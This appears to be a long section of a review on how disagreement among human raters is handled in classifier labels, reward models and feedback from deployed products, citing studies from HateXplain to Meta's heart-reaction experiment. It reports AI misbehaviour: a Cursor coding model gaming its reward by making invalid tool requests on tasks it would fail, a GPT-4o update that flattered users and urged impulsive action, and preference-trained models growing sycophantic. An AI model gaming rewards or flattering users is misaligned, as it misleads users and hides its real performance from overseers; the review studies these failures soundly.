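*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which the labels "hateful" and "offensive" overlap. The dataset contains 20,148 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three raters. Raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were divided only between "hateful" and "offensive".

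The researchers trained BERT in three ways and compared its answers with the majority labels:

| | Majority label | Soft label | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy when raters disagreed and the majority said "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers at the hateful/offensive boundary | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

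Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't fix the problem and that developers should change how they collect labels. They suggest a graded scale of harm in place of the two categories, but they haven't tested it.

The accuracy figures don't support such a strong conclusion, because they still treat the majority label as correct. Suppose a share $p$ of all people would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. If three raters split two to one, the chance that the two said "hateful" is

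$$\frac{p^2(1-p)}{p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2} = p$$

Even a perfect model would therefore match the majority label on only 60% of split votes if the public were divided 60 to 40 on every post. The models' 55–58% isn't far below that. Bazaid and Zubiaga found a similar drop in accuracy, which may partly have the same explanation. Their error rates were 30–45% on contested comments and 9–23% on unanimous ones.

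The lower confidence in wrong answers is a more useful result. Majority labels made the model most confident in its mistakes, as the theory of overconfidence predicts. The heads were much less confident in theirs, but also somewhat less accurate. The researchers averaged all 106 heads, which can hide the minority views that individual heads have learned, so this wasn't a full test of modelling raters separately. They recognise this and suggest jury learning as the next test, but HateXplain lacks the information about raters' backgrounds that jury learning needs.

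They also acknowledge that they used only one dataset and one kind of model, and that three raters per post aren't enough to separate different standards from mistakes. They do have some evidence against misreading as the cause of disagreement. The raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words that either rater highlighted were highlighted by both. Those raters had probably noticed the same thing and judged it differently.

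### Where the majority label is good enough

If a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, and both mistakes are equally bad, it only needs to know whether the comment is more likely than not to cause offence. Majority labels suit this decision, and the Arabic experiment suggests that the alternatives hardly improve it. Majority labels are less suitable when one mistake is worse than the other. If a platform thinks that leaving up an offensive joke does twice as much harm as removing a harmless one, it should remove anything with more than a one-in-three chance of causing offence. That includes the joke about children, at 40%, but a classifier trained on majority labels might put it near 0%, so the platform would leave it up.

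Majority labels also protect against careless raters. Suppose nobody who reads a text finds it offensive, but 30% of labels come from people who click at random. On average, 15% of the labels will say "offensive", and a model trained on soft labels will learn that figure. A majority of five raters will be wrong only 2.7% of the time. But the same vote would erase a sincere minority of 15%. If a developer can check the raters, it is better to remove the careless ones than to outvote everyone who disagrees. Bazaid and Zubiaga's raters, for instance, got 98.3% of hidden test questions right on average and repeated their earlier labels 93.4% of the time, which leaves much less noise for a vote to remove.

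When raters nearly always agree, majority labels discard little information. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), soft labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points over majority labels on ambiguous images and helped less on clear ones.

Having few raters per text is a weaker reason to use majority labels. Three votes give only a rough estimate of public opinion, but a majority label discards even the difference between a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote. The GoEmotions results suggest that having few labels per rater is a better reason to avoid a separate head for each rater. With only one rater per text, the majority label and the soft label are identical.

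## Reward model experiments: filtering, averaging or modelling disagreement

Unlike most classifiers, a reward model is built to train another model, such as a chatbot. The chatbot learns to write whatever scores highly, including replies that the reward model overrates, so a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better chatbot. Any method for handling disagreement therefore needs testing on the trained chatbot as well as on the reward model's accuracy.

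Suppose again that three of five raters prefer the short email to the landlord and two prefer the longer reply with the warning. The developer could drop this comparison and train on clearer ones (filtering). They could keep all five votes, so that the short email scores only slightly higher (averaging). Or they could train the reward model to predict how much opinions of each reply vary, or which people would prefer which reply (modelling disagreement).

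### Filtering by the gap in scores

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, proposed a filter that needs only one label per pair:

1. Train a reward model on all the pairs.
2. Use it to compute the gap between the two replies' scores in every pair.
3. Keep the pairs with the largest gaps and train a new reward model on those alone.
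4. Train the chatbot on the new model's scores.

They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 compared the trained chatbots' replies with the replies that raters had preferred in the dataset. These are the win rates for the best-performing share of the data in each case:

| Model and method | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share of pairs kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
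| OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Filtering beat using all the pairs every time, by 5 to 11 points. Picking the best share to keep after seeing the results inflates its scores, but the random subsets had the same advantage and still scored 6 to 11 points lower than filtering. Oddly, the filtered reward models for Llama 2 were more confident than the others but no more accurate on held-out pairs, so a developer who checked only reward-model accuracy would have missed the improvement.

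The mathematical argument for the filter is weaker than the results. A single label treats a 60% preference as if it were 100%, and Lin and colleagues work out how much this distorts the training loss. If $p$ is the share of people who would choose the labelled winner, their formula for the average squared error is

$$\left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1 - \mathbb{E}[p])^2\right] \times \mathbb{E}\left[(r_w - r_l)^2\right]$$

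Keeping only pairs with large gaps makes the first factor smaller but the second larger. If $p$ is computed from the gap with the Bradley–Terry formula, the error for a single pair is $(1-p)^2(r_w - r_l)^2$. This error is zero when the scores are equal, peaks at a gap of about 1.3, and then falls. This is therefore a reason to keep pairs with very large gaps, but not a reason to drop near-ties.

A more likely explanation is that many of the small-gap pairs had wrong or uninformative labels. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels for 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but for fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest gaps instead of the largest, the reward models trained on them did worse than chance.

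None of this shows that the filter removes contested pairs, because the dataset has only one label per pair and so has no split votes to compare with the gaps. Lin and colleagues instead had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each and found that its answers were more consistent when the gap was large. This consistency measures how certain GPT-4 was, which may have little to do with how much people agree.

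### Filtering with human checks

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtered on a much larger scale, keeping 26 million of 40 million preference pairs gathered mostly from public datasets. In the first stage, people checked labels using search engines, AI assistants and a written guideline for each pair. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human labels as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the result, looked for more pairs like the ones it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered pairs without human help. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs.

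The best model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averages 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model is almost nine times its size and averages 73.8. An experimental version that was also trained on discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, reached 88.6.

Human checks made the filtering much more effective. In a test on an early version of the data, the average score after eight rounds was 72.2 with no filtering, 74.2 with filtering by AI alone and 79.0 with human guidance. Reversing the discarded labels raised the last score to 83.0.

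The score also depended on what people could use when they checked the labels. It rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two replies, to 72.1 when they also had the guidelines, and to 74.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. Much of the gain from the tools probably came from correcting mistakes, since a search engine can show that a reply is false but not that somebody's taste is wrong. The gain from the guidelines is more questionable, because they tell people which qualities to look for and so can settle a difference in taste by instruction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences.

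The new reward model also produced better chatbots. Training Llama 3.1 8B with it raised the model's average on four chatbot benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, compared with 34.4 for the better of two earlier Skywork reward models. For Qwen2.5 7B, the new reward model raised the average from 40.0 to 52.3, and the earlier one raised it to 49.0.

### Whether the benchmarks contain contested items

Most of the seven benchmarks leave little room for legitimate disagreement. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench use questions with checkable answers, such as maths and code. RM-Bench introduces an error through small changes to a reply, then varies the style to test whether the reward model still scores the correct reply higher. RMB takes its labels from GPT-4's ratings, with human verification. RewardBench and its successor mostly test safety, reasoning, factual accuracy and instruction following. These tests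 contain few contested pairs, so a filter that removes such pairs is unlikely to do badly on them.

The exception is PPE Preference, which consists of 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. It must include many contested comparisons, but each has only one user's vote, so nobody can tell which they are. The score rose from 64.2 for the best earlier open models to 77.3, which is good evidence that careful filtering helps a reward model predict ordinary users on average. It doesn't show whether the model got better or worse at predicting people in the minority.

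### Averaging the votes

Zhang and colleagues, whose list of reasons for disagreement appeared earlier, also tested what reward models do with contested pairs. They trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every rater's label, and ran them on new comparisons. The table gives the average probability that the models assigned to the reply they scored higher:

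| Raters' votes on the new pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |

A well-calibrated model would be less confident on pairs that divided raters. These models identified some ties, but they were about as confident on split votes as on unanimous ones. Training on every label lowered their confidence on almost all pairs, not only those where raters disagreed. A small score gap also did not help identify contested pairs, with an AUC of 0.44 to 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5.

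This doesn't contradict the theory that training on every vote improves calibration. The theory applies when the relationship between an item and the chance of each answer is already known. Here the model had to learn from only about 10,000 training pairs to predict from a new pair's text that people would disagree. If reward models behave the same way on Anthropic's data, Lin and colleagues' filter keeps contested pairs about as often as clear ones, and its benefits don't come from removing contested pairs.

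Averaging looks better when the model is tested on predicting ordinary votes. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels and tested them on PPE Preference. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual vote. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Trained on MultiPref, the soft-label model scored 0.236 and the majority-label model 0.295. With HelpSteer3, the scores were 0.267 and 0.285, both worse than always answering 50%, so soft labels reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

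Soft labels also helped when a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the reward models' scores. Its quality soon fell with majority labels but held up better with soft labels. The two kinds of label gave similar results when the reward models only had to pick the best of several replies. Overconfident scores seem to do more damage when training can keep optimising for them.

### Margins when there is only one vote

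Most public datasets have too few votes per pair for soft labels. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, filled the gap with AI-generated votes. They had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and turned the result into a margin, which is a lead that the preferred reply has to reach. If $k$ of $n$ votes favour one reply, the margin and the loss are

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}, \qquad L = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

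A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, so the winner needs a score one point higher to get the same loss as it would without a margin. A 6–4 vote gives a margin of 0.2. A 5–5 vote gives no margin, so training uses the ordinary loss and still pushes the labelled winner's score above the other reply's. A soft label would instead pull the two scores together at 5–5.

They tested the method on 150 pairs of replies. Three people guessed how many out of ten members of the public would prefer each reply, and the researchers compared the average guess with the reward model's prediction. The margin raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 prompts with more than one good answer, and left it at 0.80 on the 44 prompts with a single correct answer. The largest gain, from 0.47 to 0.66, was on PRISM conversations, but there were only 25 of those. The correlation fell slightly on two of the other five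 datasets.

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the benchmark consists of guesses about public opinion. The training signal is also a weak substitute for real votes, because ten samples from one language model measure that model's uncertainty, which may be low on questions that divide people. Padmakumar and colleagues did not train a chatbot, and they say the evidence for using AI models to represent a range of human preferences is mixed.

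### Predicting a mean and a spread

A single score can't distinguish a reply that everybody finds mediocre from one that half of people love and half hate. Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed to reveal hidden context, has the reward model predict a mean $\mu$ and a spread (standard deviation) $\sigma$ for each reply. In one version, scores follow a normal distribution, and the loss when a rater prefers A to B is

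$$L = -\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model can explain a near-even vote either by giving the replies similar means or by giving at least one of them a large spread. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

The developer can then penalise spread by ranking replies on a low quantile instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. Suppose a harmful but informative answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because raters who judged helpfulness liked it and raters who judged harmlessness didn't. A polite refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1% quantile is −2.7, compared with 0.3 for the refusal, so ranking by the quantile puts the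 refusal first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data described earlier:

| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
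| Fixed score levels, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting the spread did not help by itself, since both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from penalising the spread. The models could also be used to detect that the data mixed two criteria. In the version with a mean and a spread, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when all the labels concerned helpfulness, 77% when they all concerned harmlessness, and 53% when the data included both kinds of label.

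Penalising spread is cautious, but it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant helps users on average, but the spread of 8.4 points gives it a 1% quantile of about −16, so a chatbot trained on that quantile would leave the grant out. The rule works well when a minority objects to something harmful, but poorly when a minority badly needs something that most people find slightly annoying.

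The conflict in the jailbreak test was also obvious. When Zhang and colleagues tried the mean-and-spread version on ordinary disagreement, it picked the preferred reply only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, well below the 65–68% of standard models. After they trained it on ties and on the strength of each preference, its accuracy matched the standard models', and its AUC for finding contested pairs rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the whole distribution of raters' 1–5 scores reached an AUC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate. An AUC of 0.65 is better than guessing, but a developer who used this model to remove contested pairs would also remove many clear ones.

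### Why comparisons may not reveal the spread

Part of the difficulty is that comparisons contain little information about spread. Fang and colleagues point out that if we multiply every mean and every spread by ten, the fraction in the loss above stays the same, and so do all the predicted votes. We therefore can't learn the true scale from comparisons, however many we collect.

A change of scale doesn't by itself alter which reply has the highest mean or the highest 1% quantile. The more serious problem is that most preference datasets contain only two replies per prompt. If 76% of people prefer A to B, the means could differ by 1 with both spreads equal to 1, or with spreads of 0.5 and 1.32 in either order, so we can't tell from the percentage which reply divides people more. The model has to rely on patterns across prompts, and in Fang and colleagues' tests its estimates of mean and spread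 were strongly correlated, so the spread added little.

Their solution is to add two anchor labels for each reply, which say whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the low bar, "acceptable", is at 0 and the high bar, "excellent", is at 1. If the bars are at $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of people say that the reply clears them, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

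If 98% of people call a reply at least acceptable and 2% call it excellent, its mean is 0.5 and its spread is 0.24. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the spread is 1.97. The two percentages are enough to solve for the mean and spread, and Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge as the data grow.

They trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users. These are some of the accuracies for models with 3 billion parameters:

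| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench | Trained on MultiPref: PPE Preference | Trained on HelpSteer3: RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer3: PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

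The anchors in the last row came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an AI judge. They raised accuracy on RewardBench considerably but hardly changed it on real users' votes, where plain soft labels did slightly better in one case. In the chatbot experiment, the models with anchors chose better replies than the others and stayed stable during training. The plain mean-and-spread model deteriorated as quickly as the one trained on majority labels. Choosing replies by a lower quantile also improved the quality of the replies.

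The gain probably does not come from modelling human disagreement better. The theory requires the share of people who would say that a reply clears each bar, but no people supplied anchor labels in these experiments. An AI judge or an existing reward model scored each reply, and the researchers set the bars at fixed quantiles of those scores. The anchor labels therefore gave the new model information about a stronger model's scores, which could raise accuracy even if the spread were meaningless. To rule this out, Fang and colleagues would need to give an ordinary Bradley–Terry model the same extra labels. Better still, they could ask several raters whether each reply is acceptable and whether it is excellent, much as Chua and colleagues did for acceptability in Malaysia.

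### Protecting the worst-off group

A spread shows that people disagree but not who wants what. If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, they can fit a separate reward model for each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) then trains the AI model to maximise the score of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g]$$

with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Here $\pi$ is the AI model and $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$.

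In the earlier case where the deposit warning annoys the majority, the 60% majority values the short email (A) at 1 and the email with the warning (B) at 0.2, while the 40% minority values A at 0 and B at 1. Always writing A has the highest average utility, 0.60, but gives the minority 0. Ignoring the drift penalty, the max–min rule writes A 44% of the time and B 56% of the time. This gives each group 0.56, so the average falls only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56.

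However, the rule ignores group size. If the minority were 4% of users instead of 40%, the rule would choose the same mix, and the average would fall from 0.96 to 0.56. The rule also compares scores between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding ten points to all of one group's scores could change which group counts as worst off.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF produced worse replies for a minority group when that group made up a smaller share of the data, probably because its reward model had too few comparisons to learn from. Zhang and colleagues add that this line of work relied on simulated disagreement, in which researchers defined the groups and their preferences. In real data, people within a group often disagree with each other too, as the studies of raters' backgrounds showed.

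### Adapting to each person

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should train for each person instead of looking for a compromise. An average user may not exist. If 60% of people prefer the majority style on each of three unrelated questions, such as length, formality and technical detail, only 22% prefer it on all three. Gârbacea claims that personalisation can serve people with minority tastes much better without making anyone else worse off.

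The best test of this claim is by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They invited people who had rated chatbots for PRISM to come back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries did. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model;
- a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt;
- a model trained by DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings;
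- a model trained on the same ratings but adapted to each user.

The adapted model learns a short code for each user and places it before the user's prompt. Each code is a weighted mix of components that all users share, so the model can apply what it learns about one user to others with similar tastes. Part of the training uses a generic code, which the model then uses for new users.

Participants clearly preferred the two trained models to the ordinary one and to the one with a description in its prompt. But the adapted model had only a marginal advantage over the one trained on everybody's ratings. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a diverse group of people, and little from distinguishing between them. This seriously weakens the claim that averaging fits nobody, but doesn't disprove it. People's tastes may have changed in two years, and the original replies were under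 50 words long, so the ratings may have contained little information about what each person wanted.

### The objections to personal models

The gain may be small because there is little data about each person. PRISM contains about 19.5 comparisons per user, according to *EXACT* (2026). If somebody prefers shorter replies 60% of the time, an estimate from 20 comparisons has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so it can't reliably distinguish that person from someone with no preference. When *EXACT* trained a separate reward model for each of ten PRISM users, the models predicted the users' choices with 49.6% to 58.9% accuracy, depending on the underlying language model. In a different test on PRISM users, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 63.3% accuracy for an ordinary fine-tuned reward model.

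Gârbacea replies that a few examples per person can be enough if the system starts from what it has learned about other people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses this approach to train a reward model that can adjust quickly to new users. Storage is less of an obstacle, since a single graphics processor can serve thousands of small personal add-ons to one model.

Many of the reported successes come from tests on artificial users, who are easier to predict than real people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests personal reward models on three datasets. Two contain constructed users who each favour certain qualities in a reply, and the third contains users simulated by combining existing reward models. Kirk and colleagues tested how realistic simulated users are by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. It ranked the four models in roughly the right order overall, but it predicted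 individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) took the opposite approach to Skywork's curation. From the comparisons made by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users, it kept only those on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. This gives personalized models the best chance to help, but makes the benefit look larger than it would be in everyday use.

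Another objection is that a system that learns what someone likes may learn to flatter them. In PRISM-X, training on preferences made the models more sycophantic, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and more verbose, all traits that people rewarded in short conversations. The model trained on everyone's ratings showed the same tendency, so flattery is a problem with training on short-term preferences in general. But personalisation could make it worse by teaching the model which kind of flattery works on each user. Gârbacea replies that imposing the majority's taste on everyone is also manipulation, but this doesn't remove the danger. Her proposals to let users inspect, correct and delete their profiles address it more directly.

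Finally, some behaviour shouldn't depend on who is asking. Gârbacea would let style, tone, length and technical level vary freely, require safeguards on sensitive or value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. This division is sensible, and most of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 concern the things she would let vary. But it doesn't resolve the disagreements about refusals. Raters who disagreed about whether a chatbot should help with a video game about overthrowing the government were disagreeing about what counts as harm, and someone has to settle that before anyone can apply her rule about harm.

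### Which gains reached a trained chatbot

| Method | Furthest test | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering by score gap (Lin and colleagues) | Trained chatbot | GPT-4 |
| Filtering with human checks (Liu and colleagues) | Trained chatbot | AI judges |
| Training on every label (Zhang and colleagues) | Reward model | Raters' labels |
| Soft labels (Fang and colleagues) | Trained chatbot | A larger reward model |
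| Margins (Padmakumar and colleagues) | Reward model | Three people's guesses about the public |
| Mean and spread (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Reward model | Raters' labels and jailbreak prompts |
| Mean and spread with anchors (Fang and colleagues) | Trained chatbot | A larger reward model |
| Personal training (Kirk and colleagues) | Trained chatbot | 530 of the users themselves |

Filtering has shown the largest gains in trained chatbots, but AI judges, which handle disagreement badly, measured those gains. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref comparisons that divided raters and in 73% of those on which raters agreed. They also examined the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that their model predicted would be most divisive. On 21 of these, one reply complied with a doubtful request and another refused, and WildBench's judge always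 preferred the reply that complied. Liu and colleagues used WildBench as one of the four benchmarks for their chatbots, and a chatbot that refused whenever a substantial minority wanted it to would lose points on it.

A single larger reward model would judge this question no better, since it also gives each reply one score for everybody. Only PRISM-X asked the people whose preferences were at stake, but it compared personal training with pooled training and did not test a filtered version. To compare all three approaches fairly, researchers would have to train chatbots on filtered, averaged and modelled versions of the same votes, then let raters from both sides of the split votes choose between the chatbots.

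## Deployed systems: ratings, thumbs and clicks from users

Paid raters judge what a developer shows them, usually following instructions. A company with a deployed product can also collect reactions from its users, who are far more numerous and know what they wanted from the system. Several companies have described the results of training on these reactions.

### Star ratings at eBay

eBay translates product titles for customers who shop in another language. On its Spanish site, a customer could hover over a translated title to see the English original and a prompt to "rate this translation" with up to five stars. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) studied 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles. This was bandit feedback, since customers saw only one translation of each title. About half of the titles had a five-star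 rating.

Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the titles, following written instructions. Their average ratings didn't correlate with the customers' (ρ = −0.05), but the experts also hardly agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa 0.12). The kappa is low partly because it counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. The experts' disagreement doesn't explain the missing correlation, though. Even if each expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.12, the average of three would have a reliability of about 0.29, which would still allow a correlation of up to 0.54 with a perfect measure of quality. The customers' ratings must also have been very noisy, or have reflected something other than translation quality.

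Three more experts looked at customers' ratings of 2,000 titles and said only whether they agreed. This task was easier (kappa 0.45), but the majority accepted just 42.3% of the ratings, mostly high ones. One rating they rejected was the single star customers gave to the translated title of a packet of bean seeds, a title the first group of experts had rated 4.66. The customers may have been right, because the translation left "Bean Bush" in English and merged two varieties, Purple King and Green Top Crop, into one.

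Nobody had told the customers what the stars meant, and Kreutzer and colleagues point out that a low rating might also express annoyance with the product, its picture or the purchase.

The researchers next tried to improve an English–Spanish system that had never seen product titles. They used the method for learning from a log described earlier, which makes highly rated translations more likely. They also tried ignoring the exact ratings and treating logged translations as if they were correct:

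| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.38 |
| Log with customers' ratings | 28.19 |
| Log with the same ratings shuffled at random | 28.19 |
| Five-star translations treated as correct | 34.35 |
| Equally many random translations treated as correct | 34.16 |
| All logged translations treated as correct | 34.47 |

Real ratings were no more useful than shuffled ones. In a simulation with computed scores, the same method raised BLEU by 1.8 points, and shuffling those scores removed the gain, so the method was not at fault. The six-point gains in the lower half of the table came from training on translations by eBay's existing system, which already handled product titles. Keeping only the five-star translations made no significant difference.

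A reward model trained on the star ratings didn't help either. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with customers' actual ratings. Training against it raised the predicted ratings but not BLEU, because the model greatly overrated translations with serious faults. These failures led to the controlled experiment with student raters described earlier.

### Search queries at eBay

eBay had a second source of feedback. When a customer typed a Spanish query, software translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the query. After removing cases where the query's translation or the search had probably gone wrong, Kreutzer and colleagues had 164,065 records.

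Each translated title was scored by whether it used the customer's search words. One customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that contained "bicicleta" but translated "lock" as "cerradura", so the title matched half of the query. During training, the system was rewarded for each matching word and also learned to imitate the logged translations. Without the imitation, it would have learned to write only the words of the query.

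| Training | BLEU | Query words found in the title |
|---|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| All logged translations treated as correct | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| The same, with a reward for query words | 34.52 | 68.1% |

The study reports a total gain of six BLEU points, but nearly all of it again came from seeing product titles. The reward for query words added a small but statistically significant 0.13 BLEU points. It also raised the share of matched words by 4.9 percentage points, which is unsurprising because the system trained on that measure. The system learned some better vocabulary, such as "taladro" instead of "perforadora" for a drill, but it also mistranslated "foundation" in a make-up title as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation.

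This gain is modest, but it is more than the star ratings achieved, partly because customers must type the right query to find what they want, while a careless rating has no consequences for them. They also have no reason to think about translation quality when they search, so a late delivery or an ugly picture is unlikely to affect the words they choose.

A query also contains more information than a star rating. It gives part of a correct translation in the customer's own language, and the developer can use it to score translations that no customer has seen, which avoids the main limit of bandit feedback. The click contributed less because it only linked a query to a relevant title. The comparison supports using data that people produce while doing a task, but it doesn't show that clicks are generally better than ratings.

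More recently, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains a coding model on programmers' responses to it, with a new version as often as every five hours. Programmers have a practical reason to care whether the edits they keep work. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

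A purposeful task didn't prevent the model from exploiting the reward. Cursor had discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The users' behaviour was informative in both cases, but Cursor had turned it into a reward that the model could exploit. Cursor fixed this by penalising invalid requests and changing the reward for edits.

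### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

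The update had done well in OpenAI's automated pre-release tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. It had also done well in A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

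These A/B tests were very unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give flattery a thumbs up, a model that has learned to flatter will score well on the same ratings in a test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first, shorter explanation, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the fuller account, OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the thumbs reward, better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial separately but may have contributed to sycophancy together. It believes that they weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

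For example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.8 points higher. Adding the thumbs reward leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.2. If other changes instead halve the influence of the primary reward, the honest reply is still ahead by 0.5. If both happen, the flattering reply leads by 0.3, a problem that a company would miss if it tested each change separately.

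Some outside evidence suggests that the thumbs reward wasn't the only cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from March, before the additional reward, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered that version too sycophantic as well. To measure how much each change contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time. Its account includes no such comparison.

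### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta did run an experiment that isolated the effect of user feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so they built a dataset of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. They then trained three chatbots in the same way, except for the weight on this reward:

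| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

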